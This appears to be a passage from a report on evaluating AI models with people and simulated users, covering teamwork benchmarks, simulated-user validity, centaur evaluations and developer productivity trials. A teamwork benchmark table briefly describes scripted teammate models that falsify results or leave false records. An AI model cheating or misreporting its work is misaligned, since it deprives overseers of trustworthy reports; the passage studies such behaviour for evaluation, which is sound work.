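Other tests give a model colleagues instead of a user. The colleagues are often models too, as in CentaurBench, where models advised a weaker model. The Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark, from November 2026, measures eight aspects of teamwork with 30 tasks each. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* reports results for 19 models. The table gives the percentage scores of two of the best.

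| Dimension | What goes wrong in the team | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting unsafe pressure | A teammate pushes for a dangerous shortcut | 98 | 97 |
| Reporting misconduct | A teammate falsifies or hides a result | 100 | 100 |
| Sharing and seeking information | A teammate doesn't realise that a fact they hold is decisive | 94 | 91 |
| Emotional intelligence | A teammate with a key fact gets upset and withdraws | 53 | 43 |
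| Keeping the team on track | A senior teammate gets absorbed in a minor problem | 67 | 94 |
| Handling conflict | A teammate insists on their own terms and threatens to leave | 30 | 16 |
| Taking initiative | Something the team needs is nobody's job | 73 | 87 |
| Taking over | A weaker model has cheated or left a false record | 98 | 84 |

The model under test joins a team of two to five. In most tasks, one teammate follows a branching script of fixed lines and causes the problem. Other models label each message from the tested model, for example as complying or challenging, and the label determines the scripted teammate's next line. Any remaining teammates are live language models with their own facts. A program checks the outcome.

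Each task has three versions. The model first works alone with all the facts, then in a team where everyone behaves well, and finally in a team where a teammate causes trouble. Only tasks that the model passes alone count towards its score, which separates teamwork from ability at the task. The well-behaved team provides a second check. Every model passed most tasks in that version, and scores fell by 20 to 47 points in the third.

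The score covers only tasks the model can pass alone, so it leaves out tasks the model could do only with help and doesn't show how much a team gets done. Suppose model A passes 200 tasks alone and 140 of those in a team, while model B passes 120 alone and 90 of those in a team. B scores higher, 75 percent to 70, but A's teams complete 50 more tasks. Still, the ranking changed little when the researchers scored every model on the same tasks, using estimates for the missing results.

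Some scores depend on what the researchers count as good teamwork. In the conflict tasks, a model gets half marks for holding firm without full success and none for giving in. The flagship models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic nearly always asked what their teammate needed, then accepted a weaker offer in 81 percent of runs. Yet these agreements kept most of the value available to the two sides combined, so a manager might not see them as failures.

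A simulated partner can also be just a set of probabilities. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) specifies how reliable each partner is and the penalty for each check, so the best decision can be calculated exactly. In one case, checking carries a penalty of 0.30 and reduces the expected loss by only 0.046, but six of the seven models still chose to check.

Neither test includes people. A model that copes with a scripted colleague who withdraws may also cope with an upset human colleague, but confirming this would require a test with people.

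### Three ways to check a simulator

A simulated user can be realistic in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask three separate questions:

- Resemblance: does it talk and behave as real users do?
- Average success: do models succeed as often with it as with people?
- Ranking: does it put models in the same order as people do?

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with real and simulated users.

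| | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 60 | 66 | 63 |
| Simulated users | 66 | 60 | 63 |

The simulator gets the average exactly right but ranks the models in the wrong order. A company that relied on it would buy model A, and its staff would score six points lower than with model B.

This could easily happen. Suppose model A starts work immediately and model B asks questions first. If the simulated user puts every detail into its opening message, B's questions only waste time. Real people leave details out, so asking them questions is useful.

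If two models scored 60 and 66 with real users but 75 and 81 with simulated ones, the simulation would overestimate both by 15 points but still rank them correctly. That would be good enough for a buyer choosing between the two, but not for one who needs to know whether either model is ready for customers.

### Do simulated users behave like people?

Simulated users can be hard to tell from real ones. For *SWE-Together* (2026), a test of coding agents, four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user. They mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

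Counting particular behaviours reveals larger differences. On τ-bench, Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of those from a simulated user based on GPT-4o. People were polite in 15 percent of their messages, and the simulated user was polite in 49 percent. Simulated users also gave more details at once than people did and complained less when things went wrong. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) compared simulated users with 45 participants in a cooking simulator. The simulated users reproduced most differences between kinds of people but spoke to the assistant far more often than the participants did.

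Some simulated users give agents information that real users would not have. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real user who complained that an overlay for a video game was "just like not updating". The simulated version of this user specified which function calls to fix, though finding them was part of the agent's job.

Asking a simulated user to act more naturally doesn't reliably make it more like a person. Zhou, Sun and colleagues used their findings to write a new persona for GPT-5 mini and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

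### Do models succeed as often?

GPT-5.2 completed 63.6 percent of the τ-bench tasks when real people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8 percent with the most favourable, an effect Zhou, Sun and colleagues call an "easy mode". Success fell below the human figure with four models specially trained to imitate users or people, which the researchers attribute to those models' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulator could therefore produce the same average as real people by being too helpful on some tasks and following instructions too poorly on others.

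*Lost in Simulation* shows how errors can cancel out in an average. Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 shop tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels, based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded with a simulated user. Those success rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent across the levels and averaged 50 percent. Speakers of Standard American English succeeded 50.6 percent of the time overall, but their success rates at each level differed from the simulated ones by an average of 11.7 percentage points.

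The differences were larger for some groups. Speakers of African American Vernacular English succeeded 39.4 percent of the time, and their results differed from the simulated ones by an average of 20.3 points. Among all the American participants, the success rate on the hardest tasks was 30.8 percent, compared with zero for the simulated user. Part of that gap probably comes from how the researchers sorted the tasks. If an agent fails a task five times through bad luck, the task is put in the hardest group, but the agent would probably do better on another try with any user.

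Results also depend on which model plays the user. The same GPT-4o agent succeeded 67.0 percent of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9 percent with Sonnet 4.5. Such a test can be repeated only while the same simulator is available, and companies retire old models.

Simulated users can also lead developers to work on the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues blamed the agent alone for 48.9 percent of failed conversations with simulated users, compared with 24.5 percent of those with people. A developer who saw only the simulated failures might improve the agent's database skills when customers mostly need it to notice misunderstandings.

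Training on real conversations makes a simulator more accurate. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on ChatBench participants' conversations about 237 questions and tested it on 159 others. The table shows how strongly three methods' predictions correlated with real users' accuracy on each question.

| Method | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama |
|---|---|---|
| The model's solo score, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
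| Untrained simulator | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Trained simulator | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The untrained simulator rarely made human mistakes and greatly overestimated how well people would do. It predicted their results worse than the solo score did, which needs no simulated user. Training fixed much of this, but for Llama the trained simulator was only slightly better than the solo score. Chang and colleagues also needed thousands of real conversations to train it, all with the same two models they used in the test. Someone evaluating a new model would need to know whether the simulator also works for models that weren't in its training conversations.

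### Do simulated users rank models as people do?

Both τ-bench studies kept the agent fixed in their main comparisons with people, so they can't answer this. *On Evaluating User Simulators* compares six simulators on 351 real sessions in which people asked agents to make things such as web apps, games and designs. Each simulator worked with the same nine agents. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues ranked the agents by how satisfied the simulated users seemed, then compared that ranking with one based on about 1,000 separate real sessions per agent.

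They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The best simulator reached a rank correlation of 0.67. If there were no ties, it put 30 of the 36 pairs that nine agents make in the right order. Its design came from *SimulatorArena* (2025), an earlier benchmark of 909 conversations, in which the best simulators' ratings of assistants had a correlation of 0.7 with people's.

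The table shows scores out of 100 for ranking the agents, for matching the behaviour of users as a group, and for keeping to an individual user's goals, requirements and manner. The ranking score also accounts for the size of the gaps between agents.

| Simulator | Ranking | Group behaviour | Individual user |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SimulatorArena* | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| User profile with Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
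| User profile with Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| User profile with Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| *τ²-Bench* | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The simulator using Claude Sonnet 5 behaved most like real users as a group, but it was not the best at ranking agents. Its τ was 0.44, meaning it ordered about 26 of the 36 pairs of agents correctly, while guessing would get 18. MIMESIS-9B, a small model trained specifically to simulate users, matched group behaviour fairly well but ranked the agents worst.

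A simulated user that sounds natural can still produce a bad ranking. In one pair of conversations, the simulated user asked two agents for a logo and a banner. One agent made the image files and the other only wrote prompts for the user to paste into an image generator, but the simulated user called both results "perfect".

The real ranking has weaknesses too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged both real and simulated users' satisfaction from their messages, so any bias in its judgments could make the two rankings agree more than they should. Satisfaction is also different from success, and the rankings cover only nine agents.

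*AutoSim* (2026) found similar agreement for search systems. It ranked 14 systems much as assessors at the US standards institute NIST had, with a τ of 0.65. But in a related comparison, a model that judged the search results without simulating a user agreed with the assessors about equally well, so in this case the good ranking came from judging relevance rather than imitating people.

Evaluators may not notice when a simulator ranks agents unfairly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built ten faults into a simulated user, such as approving broken work or favouring one agent. Four existing methods for checking simulators caught at most six of them, and none caught the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranks. The researchers' own method caught all ten, but the comparison favours it because they also designed the faults. The comparison still shows that a good score on existing checks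 is weak evidence of a fair ranking.

### Why looking similar isn't enough

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why partial resemblance to people doesn't justify replacing them in behavioural research, and the same problem applies to simulated users. Researchers often show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it in another where they have no human data. This can fail because the model may have seen the first setting in its training data. It can also fail when the simulated answers are nearly always right, if the remaining errors depend on what is being studied.

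In a test of two models, the thing under study is which model the user is talking to:

simulated difference = real difference + (error with B − error with A)

If a simulator adds 15 points to both models' scores, the errors cancel when the models are compared. In the example above, it adds six points to A and takes six from B, so B's real six-point lead becomes a six-point deficit. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled data with 90 percent accuracy, yet the estimate based on its labels was off by about 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

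Evaluators can correct simulated results with some human data. Suppose an agent succeeds in 75 percent of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. People then work with the agent on a random 100 of these tasks. It succeeds in 60 percent of them with people and 74 percent with simulated users. The corrected estimate for all the tasks is 75 + (60 − 74) = 61 percent. The simulator covers many tasks, and the human data corrects its average error. Comparing two agents would require human data for both, since the error may differ between them. The method reduces the need for human testing most when simulated and real users tend to succeed on the same tasks. If their results are unrelated, the thousand simulated conversations add almost no information to the hundred real ones.

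### Screening before a study with people

Defenders of simulated users can accept all this and reply that developers can use both simulation and people. A developer with 20 versions of an agent can't test them all on customers, but can run all 20 with simulated users overnight and take the best few to a study with people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues similarly suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from every domain, and reporting whether the agents rank in the same order with people.

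Screening with simulated users works well for weeding out versions that crash, ignore the policy or never finish. *AutoSim* agreed with the assessors wherever search systems clearly differed in quality, and screening mostly has to catch large differences. It works less well among the best versions. If the version that people would like best ranks sixth in simulation and the developer keeps five, the human study won't include it and so can't reveal the mistake.

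A developer who uses simulated users to screen versions of a system can check the screening by including one or two versions that did badly in simulation in the human study. If people like them, the screening isn't reliable. Using several simulators also helps, since a version that does well with only one may just suit the way that simulator behaves. The developer should keep the conversations used to improve a simulator separate from those used to check it, or the simulator may look accurate only because it has learned those conversations.

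## Tests that score a person and a model together

Simulated users can't show whether real people would catch a model's mistakes or use its advice well, so researchers have to give people and models a task together and score the joint result. Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed a general design for such tests in 2025, and other groups have since tested people with AI on programming, freelance jobs and office work.

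### What evaluators have to specify

Haupt and Brynjolfsson call their design a centaur evaluation, after the chess term for a person and a computer playing as a team. The project page from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab lists three required parts and one optional one:

- People: who takes part, and how much training they may have.
- Interface: how the two work together and submit the result.
- Scoring: how to judge the result, and how much text, computing and time the team may use.
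- Transcripts (optional): records of the sessions, which can show where a team went wrong and teach others to work better.

Evaluators might let each developer bring its own participants or recruit everyone from one pool of online workers. If developers bring their own, one with a well-trained team could outscore a rival that has a better model. A shared pool avoids this, but the results apply to people who may have had little practice with the model.

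The tasks can be new or come from an existing benchmark. ChatBench, for example, gave MMLU's multiple-choice questions to people working with a chatbot. Reusing a benchmark saves work and provides an answer key, but its builders may have removed the ambiguous items where a person would have added the most.

### The value of an extra minute

Haupt and Brynjolfsson write a team's performance as Y = fᵢ(K, L). This is a production function, which economists use to describe how much a firm produces from given amounts of capital and labour. In their formula, capital is the model's budget of text or computing (K), and labour is the person's minutes (L).

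Suppose the sales manager tries two models on her board summary. K is the same for both, and someone who knows the board scores the results out of 100.

| Manager's minutes | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With model A | 62 | 74 | 80 | 83 |
| With model B | 70 | 74 | 76 | 77 |

Without a model, she scores 58 after 30 minutes. Her uplift at 30 minutes is therefore 25 points with model A and 19 with model B. Synergy is 83 − 62 = 21 points with A and 77 − 70 = 7 with B. Model B scores higher alone, the two are level at ten minutes, and A scores higher after that.

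The value of an extra minute is the slope of the function, ∂fᵢ/∂L. With model A, the second ten minutes add 0.6 points per minute and the third ten add 0.3. With model B, the same periods add 0.2 and 0.1.

The choice of model depends partly on the cost of her time. If each point is worth $3 to the company and her time costs $1 a minute, she should stop after 20 minutes with A, because ten more would cost $10 and add only $9 of value. That leaves the company with 80 × $3 − $20 = $220. With B, she should stop after ten minutes, which leaves $212, so A is better. But if her time costs $2 a minute, the best plan is to send B's draft untouched, which leaves $210, compared with at most $202 with A.

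To estimate these slopes, evaluators have to assign time limits at random. When people choose how long to work, they tend to spend longer on tasks that are going badly, so long sessions may have low scores even if every minute helped.

The Stanford project page describes the lab's own centaur evaluations as still in preparation, so the evidence so far comes from other groups.

### CentaurEval: programming tasks built to need both partners

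*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of programming tasks intended to be difficult for either a person or a model to do alone. It was first released in December 2025 as HAI-Eval. It has 45 task templates in software engineering, machine learning and data science, each built around a fairly basic algorithm.

To make the tasks hard for models, the researchers surrounded the algorithm with incomplete requirements, diagrams, old code with little documentation, and business rules that the programmer has to work out. To make people want help, they added tedious parts such as configuration files, along with useful algorithms that university courses seldom cover. They kept a template only if a widely used model solved at most one of 20 versions of it and each model in a group of leading models solved at most one of ten.

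The 45 participants were students or recent graduates who regularly used coding agents. Each attempted two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, with an hour for each task. The agent also attempted 450 tasks without a participant, once by itself and once with a researcher who fixed procedural failures but gave no help with the problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test.

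| Condition | Tasks passed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 18.9% | 12.1–28.2 |
| Agent alone | 0.7% | 0.2–1.9 |
| Agent with procedural failures fixed | 2.9% | 1.7–4.9 |
| Person and agent together | 31.1% | 22.5–41.3 |

These agent results are for Claude Sonnet 4. Because people alone did better than the agent alone, uplift and synergy are the same here, about 12 points.

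The all-or-nothing scoring makes the agent look weaker than it was. It passed 19 percent of the individual tests by itself and 30 percent with procedural failures fixed, compared with 34 percent for people and 50 percent for teams. The agent also contributed ideas, and about half the participants said they adopted a fundamentally different approach that it suggested, such as another algorithm.

Critics often say that the results of tests with people are hard to repeat, and the intervals in the table partly support this. People alone passed 17 of 90 tasks and teams passed 28, so a repeat with other participants might find a much smaller or larger gain. However, each person worked under both conditions, which removes much of the variation in skill from the comparison, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Kulveit and colleagues recommend such designs to address the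 objection. Although nobody can repeat a particular session, other researchers can repeat the experiment and check whether the average is similar.

### What tasks chosen to defeat a model can show

Luo and colleagues kept only templates that models failed, so the agent's score near zero can't be generalized to programming as a whole. Because the agent almost never passes, a person also has almost no chance to overrule it when it is right, which is the most common disappointment in experiments with teams. The positive synergy is therefore compatible with the negative average that Vaccaro and colleagues found, especially since they also found gains where people were better than the AI.

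CentaurEval shows that there are programming tasks an agent fails on its own, and that people can still get useful help from the agent on them. The screening of tasks did not guarantee that the help would be useful. Evaluators could also use the tasks to compare interfaces or ways of working. But the benchmark can't show how common such tasks are in a programmer's week. That would require a random sample of real work, including the tasks that an agent finishes unaided.

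The results also go out of date quickly. The researchers tested models that Copilot offered in July 2025, which did not include GPT-5, and they acknowledge that the need for collaboration is "model-relative". Coding agents have improved a great deal since then, so the solo score of under 1 percent probably doesn't describe the best of them. The 450 fixed tasks make it easy to rerun the agent alone. But if a new model scored above 40 percent on its own, comparing that with the teams' earlier score of 31 would not show that people make the results worse, because those teams used the older model and people would probably do better with the new one too.

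This raises the objection that studying teams is wasted effort because people's contribution will vanish as models improve. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that people's work will instead move from writing code to deciding what to build and judging the result. More capable agents take on larger tasks, which involve more decisions, and some of those decisions depend on personal taste or on facts that only one person knows.

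That is a good reply for the board summary, where only the manager knows about the hotel order. It is weaker for CentaurEval, because the participants and the agent received the same files. People contributed a better reading of those files, not private knowledge, and a stronger model could learn to read them just as well. Even private knowledge may become available to an agent with access to the manager's email. Still, the objection isn't a reason to skip the test, because if people's contribution is vanishing, evaluators would see the value of an extra minute fall, which they can't measure without people.

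### UpBench: expert feedback on freelance jobs

A person can also contribute by reviewing work and sending it back. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 322 jobs from Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. Clients had already paid someone to do each job, so the tasks are more realistic than invented ones.

The test worked as follows.

1. Experienced freelancers wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria for each job and marked each one as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
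2. An AI agent attempted the job.
3. A freelancer marked the work against each criterion and explained what was wrong. The job counted as complete only if the work met every critical and important criterion.
4. If it failed, the agent could try again with the feedback.

| Agent's model | Complete on first attempt | Complete after feedback | Share of retried jobs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
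| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Completion rose by 11 to 14 points after one round of feedback. But the agents might have passed some of the failed jobs on a second attempt without feedback, and Yi and colleagues did not test that. If 19 of 100 failed jobs pass after feedback and 8 would have passed without it, the feedback accounts for only 11. The experiment needs a third condition, in which the agent learns only that it failed.

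The feedback was also unusually helpful, because the freelancer told the agent which criteria it had missed, and those same criteria determined whether the second attempt passed. A real client might say only that the report "doesn't feel right" and leave the agent to work out why.

Yi and colleagues offer a simple way to decide when feedback is worth paying for. If a job is worth V, and a method succeeds with probability s and costs c, its expected value is sV − c. Feedback pays for itself when V exceeds

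V* = (cost with feedback − cost without) / (success with feedback − success without)

Suppose feedback adds an average of $10 to the cost of a job. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeds 39.8% of the time without feedback and 51.2% with it, so feedback breaks even on a job worth 10 / (0.512 − 0.398), or about $88. For a job worth less, it would make more sense to take the first attempt. This assumes that a bad result costs nothing beyond the price of producing it. But a client who doesn't notice a failure may send the wrong figures to a bank, and noticing it requires reviewing the work, which is part of what the extra $10 was supposed to pay for.

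The jobs are also simpler than much freelance work, because the researchers chose low-complexity, fixed-price projects. They told the freelancers to write criteria that anyone could check within a minute or two. They acknowledge that these criteria leave out qualities such as taste and polish, which affect whether real clients accept the work. All seven researchers work for Upwork, which has a commercial interest in showing that freelancers add value.

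### CollabSkill: separating the worker's skill from the agent's

*CollabSkill* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ranked several models by how well people did with them, which neither CentaurEval nor UpBench did. The study had 93 American workers, who averaged almost ten years' experience in their occupation, complete 386 sessions on 165 tasks from GDPval and two similar benchmarks. The researchers matched tasks to workers' occupations and randomly assigned one of five agents to each session. Two AI agents then graded the finished work out of 100, using a rubric that one of them had written.

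A common objection to such rankings is that they depend on who happens to take part. Shao and colleagues deal with this by estimating the worker's skill along with the agent's:

y = s_A + s_H + ε

where y is the score of the session, s_A is the agent's skill, s_H is the worker's, and ε is chance. Each worker used several agents and each agent had many workers, so the method can tell a good agent from one that was lucky in its partners. Multiplayer video games use a similar method to rate individual players from team results.

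After every session, the method compares the team's actual score with its expected score and divides the difference among the agent, the worker and chance in proportion to the uncertainty of each. Suppose a team is expected to score 70 but scores 82. If the uncertainty, measured as variance, is 1 for a well-tested agent, 4 for a new worker and 7 for chance, the agent's estimate rises by 12 × 1/12 = 1 point and the worker's by 12 × 4/12 = 4 points. The method attributes the other 7 points to chance.

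Three of the agents had similar interfaces but used different companies' models. The table compares their skill ratings with their average scores when they did the same tasks alone. The two columns are on different scales, so only the rankings can be compared.

| Agent | Rating with workers | Score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Codex | 71.3 | 78.0 |
| Gemini CLI | 69.6 | 79.4 |

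The order is exactly reversed. The solo scores are close together, so part of the reversal may be chance, but a buyer who relied on them would have chosen the agent that people did worst with. The interface also mattered. Claude Cowork, a desktop program for non-programmers, came first with 76.7, although it used the same model as Claude Code.

These rankings are less certain than the statistical model implies. It puts the probability that Claude Cowork is better than Claude Code at over 99.9 percent, but when Shao and colleagues repeatedly resampled their sessions, Cowork came first only 71 percent of the time. The formula also assumes that each agent helps everyone equally. If office workers do best with Cowork and programmers with Claude Code, a single rating per agent can't capture that, and a different mix of participants would change the ranking. The method therefore corrects for how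 good participants are with AI in general, but not for how well they suit a particular agent.

Workers in the top quarter for estimated skill beat the same agent working alone in 74 percent of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in 27 percent. Some of this gap arises because the researchers used the same sessions, about four per worker, both to estimate skill and to make the comparisons. Anyone who had a few lucky sessions would land in the top group and also win those comparisons. A fairer test would estimate skill from some of each worker's sessions and use the rest for the comparisons.

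Workers' skill in using the agent seemed to matter more than how much they used it. Sessions with more signs of skilled use scored somewhat higher (a correlation of 0.26), but the number of messages made no clear difference.

CollabSkill's 386 sessions cost about $7,700 in basic pay, at $20 per completed task, excluding bonuses, fees and the researchers' time. Testing an agent alone is no longer always cheap. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* lists one agent that cost $1,577 to test on a set of web-browsing tasks, about a fifth of the CollabSkill payments. But another agent scored slightly higher on the same tasks for $171. Evaluators can also start a solo test at any time, while tests with people require weeks of recruitment. That delay may be a bigger obstacle than the money, since developers now release models so often.

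In all three tests, people worked on someone else's task. The CollabSkill workers knew their occupation but not the particular client, and the Upwork reviewers could not see the client's messages. The tests therefore measure expertise and skill with AI better than they measure the kind of knowledge the sales manager has about her own board.

### Should team scores be the default?

Kulveit and colleagues want developers to publish team results alongside solo scores whenever they release a model. To keep this affordable, they propose three tiers:

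1. Solo benchmarks, to check basic abilities quickly and cheaply.
2. Stand-ins for people, such as simulated users, to try out ways of working together.
3. Tests with real participants, for systems close to release or for kinds of work that nobody has tested yet.

This division of labour is sensible, but the middle tier is the weakest because results from simulated users only partly match results from people on which models are best.

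Kulveit and colleagues also vary the measures with the kind of collaboration, since no single score would suit them all.

| Kind of collaboration | Example | What to measure first |
|---|---|---|
| Working together live | Programming in pairs | Smooth exchange, turn-taking |
| Taking turns | The AI drafts and a person edits | Improvement in quality, ease of revision |
| Advice | The AI recommends and a person decides | Whether people override it at the right times |
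| Supervision | The AI decides and a person monitors | Errors caught, attention over time |

Wang and colleagues argue for this kind of test for coding agents. They cite a 2025 survey in which 84 percent of developers used AI tools but nearly half of those did not trust the output. They also note that about 850 tasks in the SWE-bench programming benchmark come from one project, Django, yet solving earlier tasks doesn't help an agent with later ones. A human colleague would learn the project's conventions. Aristidou's *AI benchmarks are broken. Here’s what we need instead* (2026), in *MIT Technology Review*, goes further and proposes evaluating AI within teams and their workflows over time.

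Much of this is human-computer interaction, a field that has studied for decades how people use software. Wang and colleagues recommend borrowing from that research. One study they cite sorts programmers' time with an AI assistant into 12 activities, such as writing a request or editing a suggestion.

Kulveit and colleagues answer that the older methods don't transfer easily to AI leaderboards. Researchers usually measure trust or mental effort with questionnaires and trained observers, which is impractical with hundreds of remote and often anonymous entries. A leaderboard would have to estimate trust and mental effort from session records, and someone would first have to show that the estimates are accurate, especially if developers then train models on them.

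### Do benchmarks steer developers towards replacing workers?

Supporters of team scores usually make two claims. The first is that solo scores don't measure how well people do with a model. The second is that developers improve whatever benchmarks measure, so solo benchmarks lead them to build systems that replace workers. Haupt states the second claim strongly on the Stanford project page: "We self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily." The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

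There is good evidence that models compare differently when tested with people than when tested alone. The results of people using GPT-4o and people using Llama were much closer than the two models' own results. In CollabSkill, three agents ranked in the reverse of their solo order. Wang and colleagues also cite Copilot Arena, which collects programmers' preferences during everyday work and ranks models quite differently from fixed benchmarks.

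The steering claim depends on several more steps, and the evidence for each is weaker than for the one before. The first step, that developers train models on the kind of task that benchmarks contain, is clearly true. Wang and colleagues list three collections of training tasks (SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym) that teach coding agents to finish work alone, with the results checked automatically.

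A few experiments suggest that training guided by solo benchmarks produces worse partners than some other kind of training would. People were more satisfied with CollabLLM, which learned from the outcomes of whole conversations, than with the comparison model. In the test by Wongchamcharoen and colleagues, the model that did the work best usually wasn't the best adviser, though it was advising another model, not a person. But stronger models have generally made translators and consultants faster, even though solo benchmarks guided much of the progress.

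The last step is that companies would build different products if researchers changed the benchmarks. Kulveit and colleagues argue for this but do not measure it. Companies' product decisions could equally shape the benchmarks. If customers will pay more for a system that does a whole job, companies have a reason to build one whatever benchmarks researchers publish, and may design their own to show it off.

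Wang and colleagues mention the change from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, when OpenAI trained its models on human preferences and got a much better conversational partner. The example supports the idea that the training goal matters, but OpenAI didn't make that change in response to a benchmark that scores a person and a model together.

Usage figures don't settle the matter either. Shao and colleagues cite an analysis from early 2025 that classed 57 percent of conversations with Claude as helping a person and 43 percent as automating the task. Kulveit and colleagues cite later figures from Anthropic, which put the share of helping conversations at 47 percent in 2025 and 52 percent in 2026. These figures show no steady shift towards automation, but they describe how customers used one company's models, not what its developers were aiming for.

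Changing the default score might not produce better partners. A developer can raise the team score by making the model so good that people only have to copy its answers, which is what the critics want to avoid. Ranking models by synergy can instead reward a developer for making the model worse. Suppose people score 60 alone, the model 80 and the team 82, for a synergy of 2. If the developer weakens the model so that it scores 60 alone and teams score 78, synergy rises to 18 even though users get worse results. Evaluators would have to publish together the team score, both solo scores and the time the person spent, so that readers can see when synergy has risen at the expense of results.

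### Where solo tests are the right instrument

Some systems have to work without help. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which need thorough testing on their own even though people share the road with them, monitor the fleet and may have to take over. An agent that will answer customers overnight, unsupervised, also needs testing on its own. The company needs to know how often it fails, and a score from tests with an attentive partner would be too optimistic.

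Solo tests are also better for checks that developers repeat constantly, such as whether the latest change made a model worse at arithmetic, because keeping the test identical matters more there than making it realistic. Solo scores are also needed to estimate how much of a job AI could take over and to calculate synergy.

Whether a safety test should include a person depends on who would cause the harm. Evaluators should test an agent alone if the worry is that it could break into computer networks by itself. But if the worry is that someone might use a model to design a biological weapon, Kulveit and colleagues point out that evaluators are assessing a person and an AI together, and that testing only the AI would greatly underestimate the risk.

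## Workplace trials and records of real use

Trials and records from real workplaces cover people doing their own tasks, while most tests that score a person and a model together use someone else's. A sales manager preparing a summary for her board, for example, knows the board, needs the summary for a real meeting and will have to answer for any mistakes in it. Evaluators gain this context but usually lose some control. Employees rarely do identical work, so it is hard to score them on one scale. Once everyone in a company uses AI, evaluators also have nobody left working without it for comparison.

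### Experienced programmers who were slower with AI

A randomised trial can let people work on their own tasks and still provide a comparison. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, which METR ran with 16 developers of large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their project for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

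1. Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and requests for features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.
2. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI for that issue. If so, they could use any AI tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
3. The developer did the work, usually recorded their screen, and submitted the code to the project, where another developer typically reviewed it.
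4. The developer reported how long the work had taken, including any changes after the review.

The result is the percentage change in time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

Over 246 tasks, developers took an estimated 19 percent longer with AI than without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted larger savings, of 39 and 38 percent respectively.

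Because the developers listed their tasks before random assignment, AI could not change what counted as a task. Counting lines of code or finished changes can mislead researchers, because a developer with AI may write longer code that does the same thing or split one piece of work into several.

The developers were free to ignore the AI, so they could have avoided the slowdown if they had noticed it. Some may have preferred an easier way of working even if it took longer, but their own estimates suggest that most misjudged their speed. A company that measures the benefit of AI by asking its staff could be misled in the same way.

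The slowdown is a historical result that applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their code extremely well, worked to high standards and in many cases had never used Cursor. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations, found evidence that five of them contributed, and warned against applying the result to other settings or later models.

### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

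In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with newer tools. It included ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. METR (2026) published these results the following February:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
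| New developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero. METR also considers the data unreliable for estimating the size of the effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

More developers than before refused to join METR's trial because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 percent said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for the same reason. One developer described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

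Suppose a developer has 100 tasks. Sixty of them take two hours with or without AI. The other 40 take five hours without AI and one hour with it. The trial's result depends on how many of those 40 the developer submits.

| Tasks submitted | Average hours without AI | Average hours with AI | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 3.20 | 1.60 | −50% |
| The 60 ordinary tasks and 10 of the others | 2.43 | 1.86 | −24% |
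| Only the 60 ordinary tasks | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |

The coin flip is fair in every row, and each result is correct for the tasks submitted, but only the first row describes the developer's work as a whole. Adding participants would not fix this if they all held back the same kinds of task. Losing enthusiastic developers has a similar effect on the average across people.

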